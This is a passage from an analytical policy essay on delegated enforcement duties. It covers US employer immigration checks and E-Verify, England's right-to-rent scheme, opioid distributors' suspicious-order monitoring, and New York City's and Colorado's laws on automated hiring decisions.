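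The penalty counts overstate how much inspectors cared about the form itself. By September 1989 the INS had cited employers for 36,354 paperwork violations and 3,240 violations for employing unauthorised workers (GAO's summary gives the second figure as about 3,500). The first number is inflated because one fine could cover dozens of blank forms. INS policy also reserved paperwork fines mostly for employers who had ignored an educational visit, or who had unauthorised workers on the premises when the INS could not prove the employer knew they were unauthorised.

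GAO's sample of closed cases supports this reading. Of an estimated 702 fines, about half were for knowingly employing unauthorised workers, and another 256 were for paperwork violations at workplaces where the INS had caught such workers. Inspectors often pursued the right employers and used the charge they could prove. An employer who noticed this would still conclude that completing the form was the best protection.

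The INS seldom checked whether a fine had worked. GAO found 224 closed cases in which an employer had employed at least one unauthorised worker, and the files recorded a follow-up in only 31. In one of those, the employer had paid $6,000 for violations that included knowingly employing four unauthorised workers. The INS then received a tip that the employer had rehired one of them, and fined the employer another $4,000.

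### Why the counterweight was light

By the end of October 1989, the Office of Special Counsel had received 708 discrimination complaints, while the INS had issued more than 3,500 notices of fines. The Office had closed 518 of the complaints, 83 of them with a settlement, and four employers had paid a civil penalty. For 1990, the INS had $71 million to enforce the penalties for hiring unauthorized workers, about 20 times the Office's $3.5 million.

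Money is only part of the explanation, because false alarms are also harder to detect than unauthorised workers. A real applicant in the Hispanic tester's place would have had no reason to complain when told that the shipping job was filled. Only the comparison with his partner exposed the lie. A rule against false alarms that depends on complaints will miss most of them, because rejected applicants cannot see how the employer treated anyone else. Inspectors can find unauthorised workers by visiting the workplace.

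The ban on discrimination can also discourage honest scrutiny. Jenks, a witness before the House Education and Workforce Committee, said that if an employer accepts documents that turn out to be forged, the government may hold it liable for employing an unauthorised worker, but if it asks for additional documents, the employee may sue. The safest response is to accept whatever looks plausible and file the form. GAO found no evidence that anyone was using frivolous complaints to harass employers, so employers' fear may have been exaggerated, but they acted on it.

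GAO found that employers discriminated because they did not understand the law and were unsure how to establish who could work, and because forged documents added to their doubts. The share of employers who said they understood the form fell by 31% between 1988 and 1989, even as more of them learned of the law. About 78% wanted a simpler or better system, and employers who had reported discriminating were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to want one.

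In the terms of Takáts's model of bank reporting, these employers had a very weak signal. An employer who can't tell a genuine card from a forged one may judge by the applicant's accent instead. GAO therefore recommended fewer, harder-to-forge documents and proposed giving them to everyone in the workforce, including citizens. The weakness of this diagnosis is that prejudiced employers would also welcome a better system, or at least say they would, and better cards would not make them less prejudiced.

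Congress did not try the remedy. GAO later reported that Congress had kept the penalties and, after hearings in April 1992, planned no changes to the checks.

### E-Verify

In 1996 Congress authorised a pilot of what became E-Verify, a system that compares the details on an employee's form with government records. It is voluntary for most employers, but many federal contractors must use it, and 22 states had required it in some form by 2015. If the records do not match, the employee has eight working days to contest the result and may keep working while the agencies investigate.

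The first large error was that the system was too lenient. Westat, a research company that evaluated it for the government, estimated that it cleared about 54% of the unauthorised workers it checked, according to CBS News' *Employers Clear 54% of Illegal Workers*. Security Magazine reported from the same evaluation that the system was right 96% of the time. Both figures can be true because most new employees are authorised to work.

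The breakdown in the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* makes it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened to every 10,000 workers:

| | Authorised workers | Unauthorised workers |
|---|---|---|
| System clears them | 9,320 | 330 |
| System flags them | 70 | 280 |

A system that cleared everybody would have been right about 94% of the time, so the 96% accuracy rate is much less impressive than it sounds. The flags were still fairly informative, since about 80% of the people flagged were unauthorised, compared with 6% of all those checked.

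Most of the unauthorized workers E-Verify missed were using borrowed identities. If a worker presents a valid-looking document with the name and number of a real person who is authorized to work, the records match and the system clears the worker. NumbersUSA (2025), which campaigns for lower immigration, measures E-Verify's accuracy by the share of cases the system clears automatically (98.32% in figures it updated in March 2026), which counts every impostor cleared this way as a correct result.

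The government has tried to use photographs to stop impostors. For some documents, E-Verify shows the employer the picture from government records, and the employer decides whether it matches the one on the worker's card. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021) that USCIS, the immigration agency that runs the system, could not monitor whether employers compared the photographs at all. In 2019 E-Verify cleared about 280,000 non-citizens without the photo step. Most people prove their identity with a driver's licence, for which the system had no photographs.

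An employer using E-Verify is a person overseeing a computer's output. Employers were supposed to compare the name they had typed in with the name the system returned. Westat found that they seemed to do this infrequently and recommended that the software do it instead, according to USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*.

The share of authorised workers who wrongly received an initial mismatch fell from 0.7% in 2005 to 0.3% in 2010, but these errors did not affect all groups equally. Naturalised citizens were especially likely to receive one, because older naturalisation records often lack a Social Security number. According to another GAO report, people whose names differ between documents also receive mismatches, and this happens more often to foreign-born workers.

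About 191,000 workers received a final refusal in 2009. Westat judged some 94% of these refusals correct, which implies that the system wrongly rejected more than 11,000 authorised workers. Employers could have prevented most of these errors. Westat estimated that almost 99% of refusals would have been correct if every employer had told its workers about the mismatch and explained clearly how to contest it.

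### Raids in 2026

The form and E-Verify do little to prevent unauthorized hiring when the person responsible for the check is helping people to pass it. Gonzalez and Ruelas (2026), in *E-Verify flaws exposed in ICE raid at Phoenix sports grill*, report on an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) raid in Phoenix at Zipps, a restaurant chain with 14 locations. A kitchen manager admitted overseeing the hiring of mostly undocumented workers with fraudulent papers.

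A complete file can protect an employer from a fine for knowingly employing unauthorized workers, but not from losing workers in a raid. *Trump's Great Persecution* (Solis, Snow and Ferriss, 2026) describes a severe blow to the industries that rely most on immigrants. Employers who fear such losses have a new reason to check papers carefully, but also to avoid foreign-looking applicants whose papers are valid. Nobody has yet repeated GAO's audit to find out which response is more common.

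Punishment in court is much less certain for employers. According to Beck (2026), in *Family owners of a beloved West Virginia Mexican restaurant found not guilty*, ICE arrested 650 immigrants in West Virginia in an operation called Country Roads, and a local jury then acquitted the owners of a Mexican restaurant. The acquittal did not undo the arrests, though one verdict is little evidence about employers in general.

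### Landlords in England

Britain's right-to-rent scheme began in five areas of the West Midlands in December 2014 and covered the rest of England from February 2016. Before a new tenancy, the landlord must check that each adult who will live in the property has the right to rent. Most people without permission to be in the country do not have this right.

The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R* (2020) sets out the penalties as they stood that year. A landlord who let to a disqualified person faced a civil penalty of up to £3,000. A landlord who knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the tenant was disqualified could go to prison for up to five years and lose the right to let property. Landlords could avoid the civil penalty if they had seen and copied the prescribed documents beforehand, or if an agent was responsible for the check.

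A careful landlord therefore runs little risk of a fine, whoever the tenant is. But a landlord choosing between several applicants may still prefer one with a British passport, because that document settles the tenant's status permanently. A tenant with time-limited permission needs a second check later, and if that permission ends, the landlord may lose the tenant or have to go to court for possession. The landlord loses nothing by preferring the passport holder. Banks dropped small remittance firms because checking them was expensive, but in a crowded rental market even a slightly more troublesome check may be enough to make a landlord choose someone else.

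The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, surveyed landlords and sent them enquiries from invented tenants. Shelter's *Is Right to Rent causing discrimination?* reports that the charity found nearly half of landlords were less likely to rent to someone without a British passport. The government replied that the research gave no clear evidence that the Right to Rent scheme was the cause. It cited its own trial in the West Midlands, where the Home Office's *Evaluation of the Right to Rent scheme* had found no systemic discrimination against ethnic minority renters. The official inspector of borders and immigration later criticised the Home Office, the interior ministry, for failing to assess the scheme's effect on discrimination. The ministry rejected a wider evaluation at the time, according to The Independent.

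#### Two courts

The Joint Council took the government to court. In March 2019 the High Court ruled that the scheme caused landlords to discriminate and was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Local Government Lawyer, the judge wrote that the Home Office had "not come close" to justifying it. He also held that extending the scheme to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland without further evaluation would be irrational.

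The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in April 2020. It accepted that the scheme led landlords to discriminate against people without British passports, on the basis of their actual or perceived nationality, but held that this was justified, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government successfully appeals in ‘Right to Rent’ case* (2020). Although the two courts agreed about how landlords responded to the duty, they disagreed about whether the public benefit was worth the harm.

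#### The government's larger test

The Home Office did commission a second evaluation, *Right to Rent scheme* (Banerjee, Green and Scanlon, 2023). Testers sent 2,408 enquiries to landlords and letting agents, and 1,976 received a response. The testers in each pair differed in just one characteristic, either ethnicity, nationality or the type of document they held. The study also had the comparison group that GAO had lacked, because the scheme did not apply in Wales. If the scheme caused discrimination, ethnic minority testers should have fared worse in Bristol and Stoke than in Cardiff and Wrexham.

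In the English cities, landlords and agents were 0.8 percentage points less likely to tell minority testers than white testers that a property was available. In the Welsh cities, they were 2.9 points more likely to do so. The 3.7-point difference between the countries was not statistically significant, and the evaluation found no significant increase in racial discrimination that it could attribute to the scheme.

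This is less reassuring than it sounds. Only about 150 testers of each kind received a response in each country, so the margin of error is roughly 16 points either way. The scheme could have made a large difference to minority renters without this test detecting it.

The timing of the test matters even more, because the enquiries stopped before anyone offered a tenancy, and 59% of the testers were never asked for any document. Many landlords check the right to rent as one of the last steps, so the study mostly measured how landlords behaved before they reached that check. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that only a full application would have tested the scheme properly, but believe the result would have been much the same. They could not take the enquiries further because of the pandemic and research rules against wasting landlords' time.

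Some of the other findings fit the courts' view better. In a survey of 300 landlords, 83% felt confident about checking a UK passport, but only 39% about checking a European identity card. Fourteen per cent would not rent to a British citizen without a passport, which suggests that the duty can also exclude people who have lived in the country all their lives. Nine per cent (26 landlords) said the scheme had led to discrimination. Atkinson, a critic of the scheme, treats this as the government's own confirmation of discrimination, but most of the 26 could give only a vague example or none.

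The evidence makes some discrimination probable. Landlords admitted to the preference, they had a clear motive for it, and two courts found it after hearing both sides. The extent of the discrimination is unknown because the comparison of England with Wales was too small and ended too early to measure it.

### Whether easier checks reduced discrimination

GAO based its remedy on the assumption that employers discriminated because they were uncertain. If so, a quick and reliable check should make them more willing to consider foreign-looking applicants. Jenks made this argument for E-Verify, which lets an employer rely on the government's answer instead of learning to spot forged cards.

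The American evaluations measure how often E-Verify is right about the workers whose details employers enter, so they do not test the claim. An employer who rejects an applicant because of an accent never enters that applicant's details, so E-Verify could become perfectly accurate without anyone learning whether such rejections had become less common. A new paired audit comparing employers that use E-Verify with similar ones that do not would come much closer to testing the claim.

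Britain offers a more direct test, and the result is discouraging. Some people with a right to rent, such as asylum seekers, have no document that a landlord can inspect, so the landlord must confirm their status online with the Home Office. If the Home Office does not answer within 48 hours, the landlord may go ahead as if the tenant qualified. The law makes this check easy and safe for landlords, but when testers asked landlords or agents to carry one out, 85% received no response, according to Shelter, a housing charity that opposes the scheme. In the government's evaluation, where testers did not have to open with such a request, 82% received a response. The two exercises also differed in other ways, so the request may not explain the whole gap.

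A likely reason is that only certain tenants needed the online check. Applicants who asked for it revealed that they had no British passport, and the landlord could reply to someone else instead. GAO had anticipated this problem in 1990, when it insisted that any new document should go to the whole workforce. E-Verify comes closer to that principle, because employers that use it normally check every new employee. But its remaining false alarms most often affect people born abroad, and an employer who has dealt with a few of these errors may start to see foreign-born applicants as more trouble.

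## Drug distributors' duty to flag suspicious opioid orders

Drug distributors buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies, and American law requires them to identify orders that may supply the illegal trade. A distributor that refuses an order loses a sale, whereas a landlord who turns away a tenant can usually find another. With opioids, the addictive painkillers behind the country's worst drug crisis, the orders that most needed checking often came from the distributors' biggest customers.

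### The rule and its supervisor

Only registered companies, pharmacies and doctors may handle drugs such as oxycodone and hydrocodone, two common prescription opioids. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers and supervises these handlers to prevent diversion, the transfer of legal drugs to illicit use. Each distributor must therefore design and operate a system that detects suspicious orders, and must report those orders to the DEA when it discovers them. Under the regulation, an order is suspicious if it is unusually large, unusually frequent or substantially different from the normal pattern.

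In 2007 the DEA made clear that distributors must also refuse to ship suspicious orders. But a federal court later said that, after reporting an order, a distributor can either refuse it or investigate and ship it if diversion looks unlikely.

The DEA's supervision of distributors was limited. *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff report, found that the agency had two diversion investigators in West Virginia in 2006, when the state's overdose death rate was one of the two highest in the country. The DEA's database covered every distributor's shipments, but before 2010 the agency used it mainly to strengthen cases against targets it had already found. The agency declined to approve any company's monitoring system, and distributors complained that they heard little about what it did with their reports.

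### Limits that the distributors set themselves

AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), Cardinal Health and McKesson, which sell between 85% and 90% of the opioids that pharmacies buy, had monitoring systems that looked thorough on paper. They had large compliance teams, vetted new customers and visited existing ones. They also gave each pharmacy a monthly limit, or threshold, for opioids. An employee had to review any order that reached the limit before it could ship. If the employee found the order suspicious, the company was supposed to refuse it and tell the DEA.

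The companies chose their own formulas, which Keenan (2025), in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, sets out in an opinion for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court:

- AmerisourceBergen took the pharmacy's average monthly orders over the previous four months and multiplied by three.
- Cardinal took the average for pharmacies of the same size and multiplied by four.
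- McKesson multiplied the pharmacy's own past purchases by a certain factor.

AmerisourceBergen's formula allows orders to grow quickly. Suppose a pharmacy has been ordering 10,000 pills a month, so its limit is 30,000. If it orders just under the limit every month, and the company recalculates each time, the limit rises to 45,000, then about 71,000, then about 117,000. In four months the pharmacy can increase its orders almost twelvefold without triggering a review. The formula is even less likely to flag a pharmacy that has always supplied addicts, because the limit is based on the pharmacy's own high past orders.

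The companies also raised limits by hand. Over two weeks in June 2008, Cardinal raised the hydrocodone limit five times for the Hurley Drug Company in the small town of Williamson, West Virginia, to 155,000 doses a month, a fifteen-fold increase. The committee found no recorded reason for any of the changes. The new limit stayed in force for nearly three years, and Hurley apparently never reached it.

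Keenan describes an AmerisourceBergen email that warned pharmacies they were near their order limits, so they could request increases and keep "a bunch of orders" from being reported to the DEA. Some McKesson employees called limit increases "almost automatic", while others at McKesson and Cardinal testified that they investigated requests properly. Raising a limit did not in itself break any DEA rule.

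A deployer of AI could control its own workload in the same way. If the retail chain's recruiters had to review only the applicants who scored just below the interview cut-off, nobody would reread the application of the woman the tool had placed near the bottom.

### One pharmacy in Kermit

Kermit, West Virginia, had 406 residents and a pharmacy called Sav-Rite No. 1. In May 2007 McKesson introduced a monitoring programme with a starting limit of 8,000 hydrocodone doses a month. That month McKesson employees noticed how much Sav-Rite was dispensing and marked the pharmacy for follow-up. On 12 June McKesson's lawyer told the DEA that the company had made initial inquiries about all its customers except chains and veterans' hospitals.

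McKesson kept shipping to Sav-Rite after the May warning. Its shipments over 2007 averaged 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day, or about 24 for every resident of Kermit, although the pharmacy presumably also had customers from elsewhere. In a 30-day month, that came to 289,500 pills, 36 times the limit. McKesson visited the pharmacy on 14 November and then stopped supplying it. The committee estimated that McKesson had shipped it about two million hydrocodone pills since the warning.

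McKesson gave the committee a file on Sav-Rite that contained only a two-page statement in which the owner said he filled only legitimate prescriptions. McKesson's chief executive, John Hammergren, told Congress that the company should have ended the relationship sooner and that its systems had not been automated enough. But employees had spotted the pharmacy in May, so better software alone would not have stopped the shipments.

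Sav-Rite stayed in business after losing McKesson. Between 2006 and 2012 it received more than 13 million doses of hydrocodone and oxycodone, less than half of them from McKesson. Four Rite Aid pharmacies in the same area each received at most 2.7 million over a longer period. Under Kraakman's conditions, wrongdoers must not be able to avoid the gatekeeper by going elsewhere, but Sav-Rite had other distributors. The DEA also let the pharmacy stay registered for more than two years after a 2009 raid closed its owner's other shop.

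### How many orders they reported

| Distributor | Hydrocodone and oxycodone doses sent to West Virginia | Reports to the DEA of suspicious orders from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 366 million, 2005–2016 | No comprehensive records before 2012 |
| McKesson | 300 million, April 2006–2016 | None until August 2013, then over 10,000 by December 2017 |
| AmerisourceBergen | 248 million, 2005–2016 | 792 in 2013, 3 in 2016, 5 in 2017 |

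McKesson had earlier reported customers it dropped, instead of individual orders. H.D. Smith, a smaller distributor, blocked hundreds of opioid orders from West Virginia without reporting them as suspicious.

Comparing a company's reports with its own warnings is more informative than counting reports alone, because a low count could simply mean there were few suspicious orders. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders from one pharmacy in Cabell County, West Virginia, as over the pharmacy's limit and reported 16 (about 2%). The other 759 may have had innocent explanations, but a pharmacy that exceeds its limit hundreds of times either has the wrong limit or needs much closer scrutiny.

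Reporting changed when the DEA applied pressure. AmerisourceBergen used to mail the DEA monthly copies of its suspicious-order reports while shipping the orders anyway. It began blocking them in July 2007, a month after it settled allegations that its controls were inadequate. Cardinal rewrote its policy in April 2012, a month before its own settlement. McKesson overhauled its programme in 2013, the year the DEA served a warrant on one of its warehouses. Italian banks likewise reported more after inspections that led to action. The pressure on distributors then eased. The DEA's emergency suspensions of registrations, which cover doctors and pharmacies as well as distributors, fell from 58 in the 2011 financial year to five in 2015.

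The House report has limits as evidence. The committee's majority staff wrote it mostly from documents and warned that their case studies might not represent the companies' broader conduct. Where a document is missing, an employee may have made the check but failed to file the record.

### What the courts decided

None of the settlements amounts to a court finding that a distributor broke the law. The DEA's cases against the three companies in 2007 and 2008 ended in agreements over alleged violations, two of which included multi-million-dollar fines. The three later agreed to pay up to $21 billion to end thousands of lawsuits by state and local governments. Michigan's version of that deal, National Opioid Settlement's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022), was made "without any admission of liability".

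Communities in West Virginia stayed out of the national deal, hoping for a larger sum, according to Insurance Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives $2.5 Billion Opioid Lawsuit in West Virginia* (2025). The city of Huntington and Cabell County, where more than one resident in ten was or had been addicted to opioids by 2017, took the three companies to trial. The city and county argued that the companies had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public, such as public health.

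Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the distribution of opioids, and that the companies had in any case "substantially complied" with their monitoring duties (quoted in West Virginia Record, *Judge rules in favor of opioid distributors in Huntington, Cabell cases*). He reasoned that the companies only had to avoid supplying pharmacies that served as an arm of the illegal market, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies supplied any.

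The Fourth Circuit set the judgment aside in October 2025. Keenan held that the duty applies to every order, because much of the damage is already done by the time a pharmacy joins the illegal market. A 2022 state court order, published by the West Virginia Judiciary (2023), had likewise treated identifying and reporting suspicious orders as an express duty. The appeals court told Faber to decide the case again under the correct standard and to consider the evidence about raised limits. It did not find that the distributors had broken the law.

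In November 2026 he ruled for the distributors again. *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026) reports his reasoning that doctors, mostly in good faith, had prescribed more opioids as medical standards changed. Pharmacies ordered enough to fill the prescriptions, and distributors saw only the bulk orders. The size of the shipments therefore could not show that the companies had acted unreasonably. *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules* (Beck, 2026) also reports that the plaintiffs failed to prove their case. They plan to appeal.

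Faber's reasoning identifies a limit of the duty. If most of the pills filled prescriptions that doctors wrote in good faith, even excellent monitoring of orders would have let most of the pills through. But the top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of opioid doses in a given year. An expert testified that the distributors had access to data that would have identified such doctors, and the distributors did not dispute this. The two largest prescribers eventually lost their licences.

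Winning in court is also weak evidence of how well a company checks its orders. The Oklahoma and Ohio supreme courts rejected opioid nuisance claims because of what their states' nuisance and product laws cover, not because of how well anyone monitored orders. Sav-Rite was in Kermit, outside Cabell County, so Faber's rulings do not excuse the shipments to it.

### What the national settlement changed

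The settlement included detailed monitoring rules, most of which last ten years, according to *Injunctive Relief* (2022), an exhibit to the agreement. The rules took effect on 1 July 2022 and cover independent, chain and mail-order pharmacies, according to AmerisourceBergen's *U.S. Opioid Settlement Injunctive Relief* (2022). In a presentation to California's pharmacy board, Cardinal Health (2024) listed requirements for vetting customers, visiting sites, setting thresholds, and reporting suspicious orders without shipping them.

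Two of the changes address the weaknesses in the old systems. In a notice to pharmacies, AmerisourceBergen said it would automatically cancel and report every order line its system flagged, so an employee could no longer review 775 flagged orders and report only 16. According to a critic of the settlement, the distributors must also keep the thresholds secret, which would rule out emails warning pharmacies that they are close to the limit.

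The three companies also had to set up a clearinghouse, a shared database of sales and dispensing records. Suppose a pharmacy orders 9,000 pills a month from each of three distributors, and each distributor's limit is 10,000. No distributor sees anything unusual, but the pooled records show a total order of 27,000 pills. National Opioid Settlement (2022) invites firms to build the database and describes a system for collecting, sharing and analysing data across the industry. According to Healthcare Dive, states can use the data to combat diversion.

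Pooling should make it harder for a pharmacy like Sav-Rite to spread its orders or replace one distributor with another. IPD Pharma's *Red Flags* (2023), which reproduces the settlement's list of warning signs, includes a check of clearinghouse data on customers that other distributors have dropped. But knowing about a termination is not enough. In 2015 H.D. Smith took back a pharmacy that two other distributors had recently dropped, even though the pharmacy had disclosed that one of them dropped it over its hydrocodone orders. The DEA's database had also held records of every distributor's shipments for years, but few people looked for patterns in them.

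The clearinghouse has shown little sign of results so far. McKesson says it "will be used" to analyse data, and reports no effect on diversion. The settlement's rules also bind only three companies. In August 2026 a vice president of the supermarket chain Albertsons testified that the company had failed to report its pharmacies' unusual opioid orders despite explicit DEA instructions, according to Law360's *Albertsons Didn't Flag Suspicious Opioid Orders, Judge Hears*. The judge had not yet ruled on the case.

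### Whether the new limits block legitimate prescriptions

By 2024 the distributors faced the opposite complaint. The California State Board of Pharmacy (2024) circulated a public comment asserting that the settlement was causing "real harm" to the supply of controlled drugs. It objected to the secret thresholds, and two of its three attachments were about buprenorphine, an opioid used to treat opioid addiction.

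The complaint is plausible because a threshold measures only quantity, and an honest pharmacy can have good reasons to order more, such as gaining customers when a competitor closes. Family Discount Pharmacy, another large opioid buyer in West Virginia, gave Cardinal this explanation at least three times, and the committee found no record that Cardinal had checked it. Under automatic cancellation, even a pharmacy whose explanation is true may lose its order. The same problem arises for a pharmacy near a new addiction clinic, because its buprenorphine orders will look large compared with its past ones.

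The distributor's incentives have also reversed. If it wrongly cancels an order, it now loses the profit on one sale, but if it wrongly ships one, it could breach a court-backed agreement. The suspicious-order rule doesn't penalize it for refusing a legitimate order. In the first section's example, a firm with a weak check went from accepting everyone to refusing everyone as the fine rose. A Cencora spokesperson said in 2025 that distributors walk a "legal and ethical tightrope" between providing access to medicines and preventing diversion, according to Legal Newsline. As a defendant, Cencora has a reason to say this, but the dilemma is real.

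None of this shows how many patients have gone without medicine. AmerisourceBergen told pharmacies to expect more flagged orders, but the settlement was meant to produce some increase, since the companies had reported so few orders before. Nobody can tell from the rise in McKesson's reports, from none to more than 10,000, how many of those orders were legitimate. Patients may also go without because a manufacturer cannot supply enough or because a pharmacy turns them away out of its own caution.

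The evidence suggests that the three distributors moved from complying on paper to blocking many more orders. They have probably restricted some orders too tightly, particularly for buprenorphine, but the extent is unknown. The distributors could measure it by having independent pharmacists review a random sample of cancelled orders and the prescriptions behind them. Researchers could also compare pharmacies that buy from these distributors with similar pharmacies that buy from distributors outside the settlement, before and after July 2022. If buprenorphine supplies fell only at the first group, the new limits would be the likely cause.

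## Laws on automated decisions in New York City and Colorado

Two American laws apply delegated enforcement to software that helps make decisions about people. New York City's law on hiring tools has been in force since July 2023, so researchers and auditors have had time to study how employers responded. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, repealed it before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one due to start on 1 January 2027.

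### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer in New York City that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It doesn't have to offer them review by a person instead, unless another law requires it, for example because an applicant has a disability.

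New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. They note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement.

The auditor compares how the tool treats each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144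 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although it might face a discrimination claim under another law.

Employers must audit and disclose, but nobody has to oversee individual decisions. The audits therefore cannot show whether recruiters catch a tool's errors. They would also miss what happened to the woman in the first section whose application ranked near the bottom after two years of illness, because the audit categories don't include illness or disability. If such applicants were spread evenly across the sexes and racial groups, a tool could reject all of them and still have perfect impact ratios.

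The law is still useful evidence about oversight duties because it shows how employers behave when their own description of how they use human judgment determines whether a duty applies to them.

### How human judgment takes a tool out of the law

Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer uses its score, ranking or other simplified output in one of three ways:

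- it relies on the output alone;
- it gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- it lets the output overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's decision.

An employer can therefore fall outside the law by giving human judgment slightly more weight than the score. The law applies if the score counts for 34% of the decision and the interview and work experience count for 33% each. It no longer applies if the employer shifts one percentage point from the score to the interview.

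A tool can also matter more than its official weight suggests. Suppose a recruiter's mark out of 100 counts for 60% of an applicant's total and the tool's score for 40%. Hurried recruiters give everyone between 68 and 72, while the tool's scores range from 10 to 95. The recruiters' marks can then change an applicant's total by at most 2.4 points, while the tool's scores can change it by up to 34. The tool's scores determine almost the whole ranking, but the employer can truthfully say that human judgment has more weight.

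Employers make this assessment themselves, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge it. Two employers using the same software can have different legal duties because they describe their hiring processes differently. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem by keeping ranking tools in the EU AI Act's high-risk class even when a recruiter is involved.

Some employers may have responded by giving their recruiters more say, which would improve oversight. Others may have changed only how they describe their hiring process. An applicant cannot tell which has happened, and neither can a regulator that never asks to see how the employer reaches its decisions.

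### Few audits, and what they leave out

Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as jobseekers and look for audits and notices at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Those figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may never have heard of the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have kept a completed audit private, or may have posted one where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

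Not publishing an audit can also be cheaper. A published audit with poor ratios gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the city's fines. The retail chain in the EU had a similar reason not to test its recruiters with planted errors. The legal risk may help explain why the published results look so good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study's audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

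Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Any evasion is smaller than this gap suggests, because some of that software only stores and sorts applications.

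New York City keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers and auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier results were available only to people who had saved them. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers could check their data against it.

The audits could also miss disparities among the applicants an employer actually selected. For tools that score applicants, the law has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only those at the very top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning no disparity. If the employer then interviews the top 100, and they are 70 men and 30 women, it has selected 7% of the men and 3% of the women, for a ratio of about 0.43.

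Missing information can have a similar effect, since many applicants do not state their race or sex. In another invented case, the tool selects 200 of 400 known men and 180 of 400 known women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women in that group, the true ratio across all applicants is 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that, allowing for missing data, many audited tools could fall below the four-fifths threshold. But the applicants with missing data may equally have fared the same as everyone else.

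### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found very little wrong. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The department has not accepted that non-compliance is widespread. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with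 published audits, so the reviews covered companies that had at least tried to comply and left out the much larger group that had published nothing.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received extremely few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public helpline, and most of their calls never reached the department. Operators often sent the caller to another agency, and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

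Even with a working helpline, an applicant is unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer has not told her that it uses one, just as the Hispanic tester in GAO's study could not know that the "filled" job was still open. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

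The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, improve tracking, review bias audits more closely, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating the 17 potential violations fully, though it might look at some of them. It cited limited resources.

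Employers' lawyers took the audit as a warning. In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers that they might face stricter enforcement, and in August Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the audit's findings as one of the year's important developments. The department's promises should improve how it handles employers that publish poor audits. They do much less about employers that have published nothing, and such an employer could reasonably conclude that not publishing is still safer.

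### Colorado repeals its first act

Colorado's 2024 act was much closer to the EU AI Act. It required users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care, run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. Its replacement drops all of these requirements, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to stop it, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed the act's replacement on 14 May.

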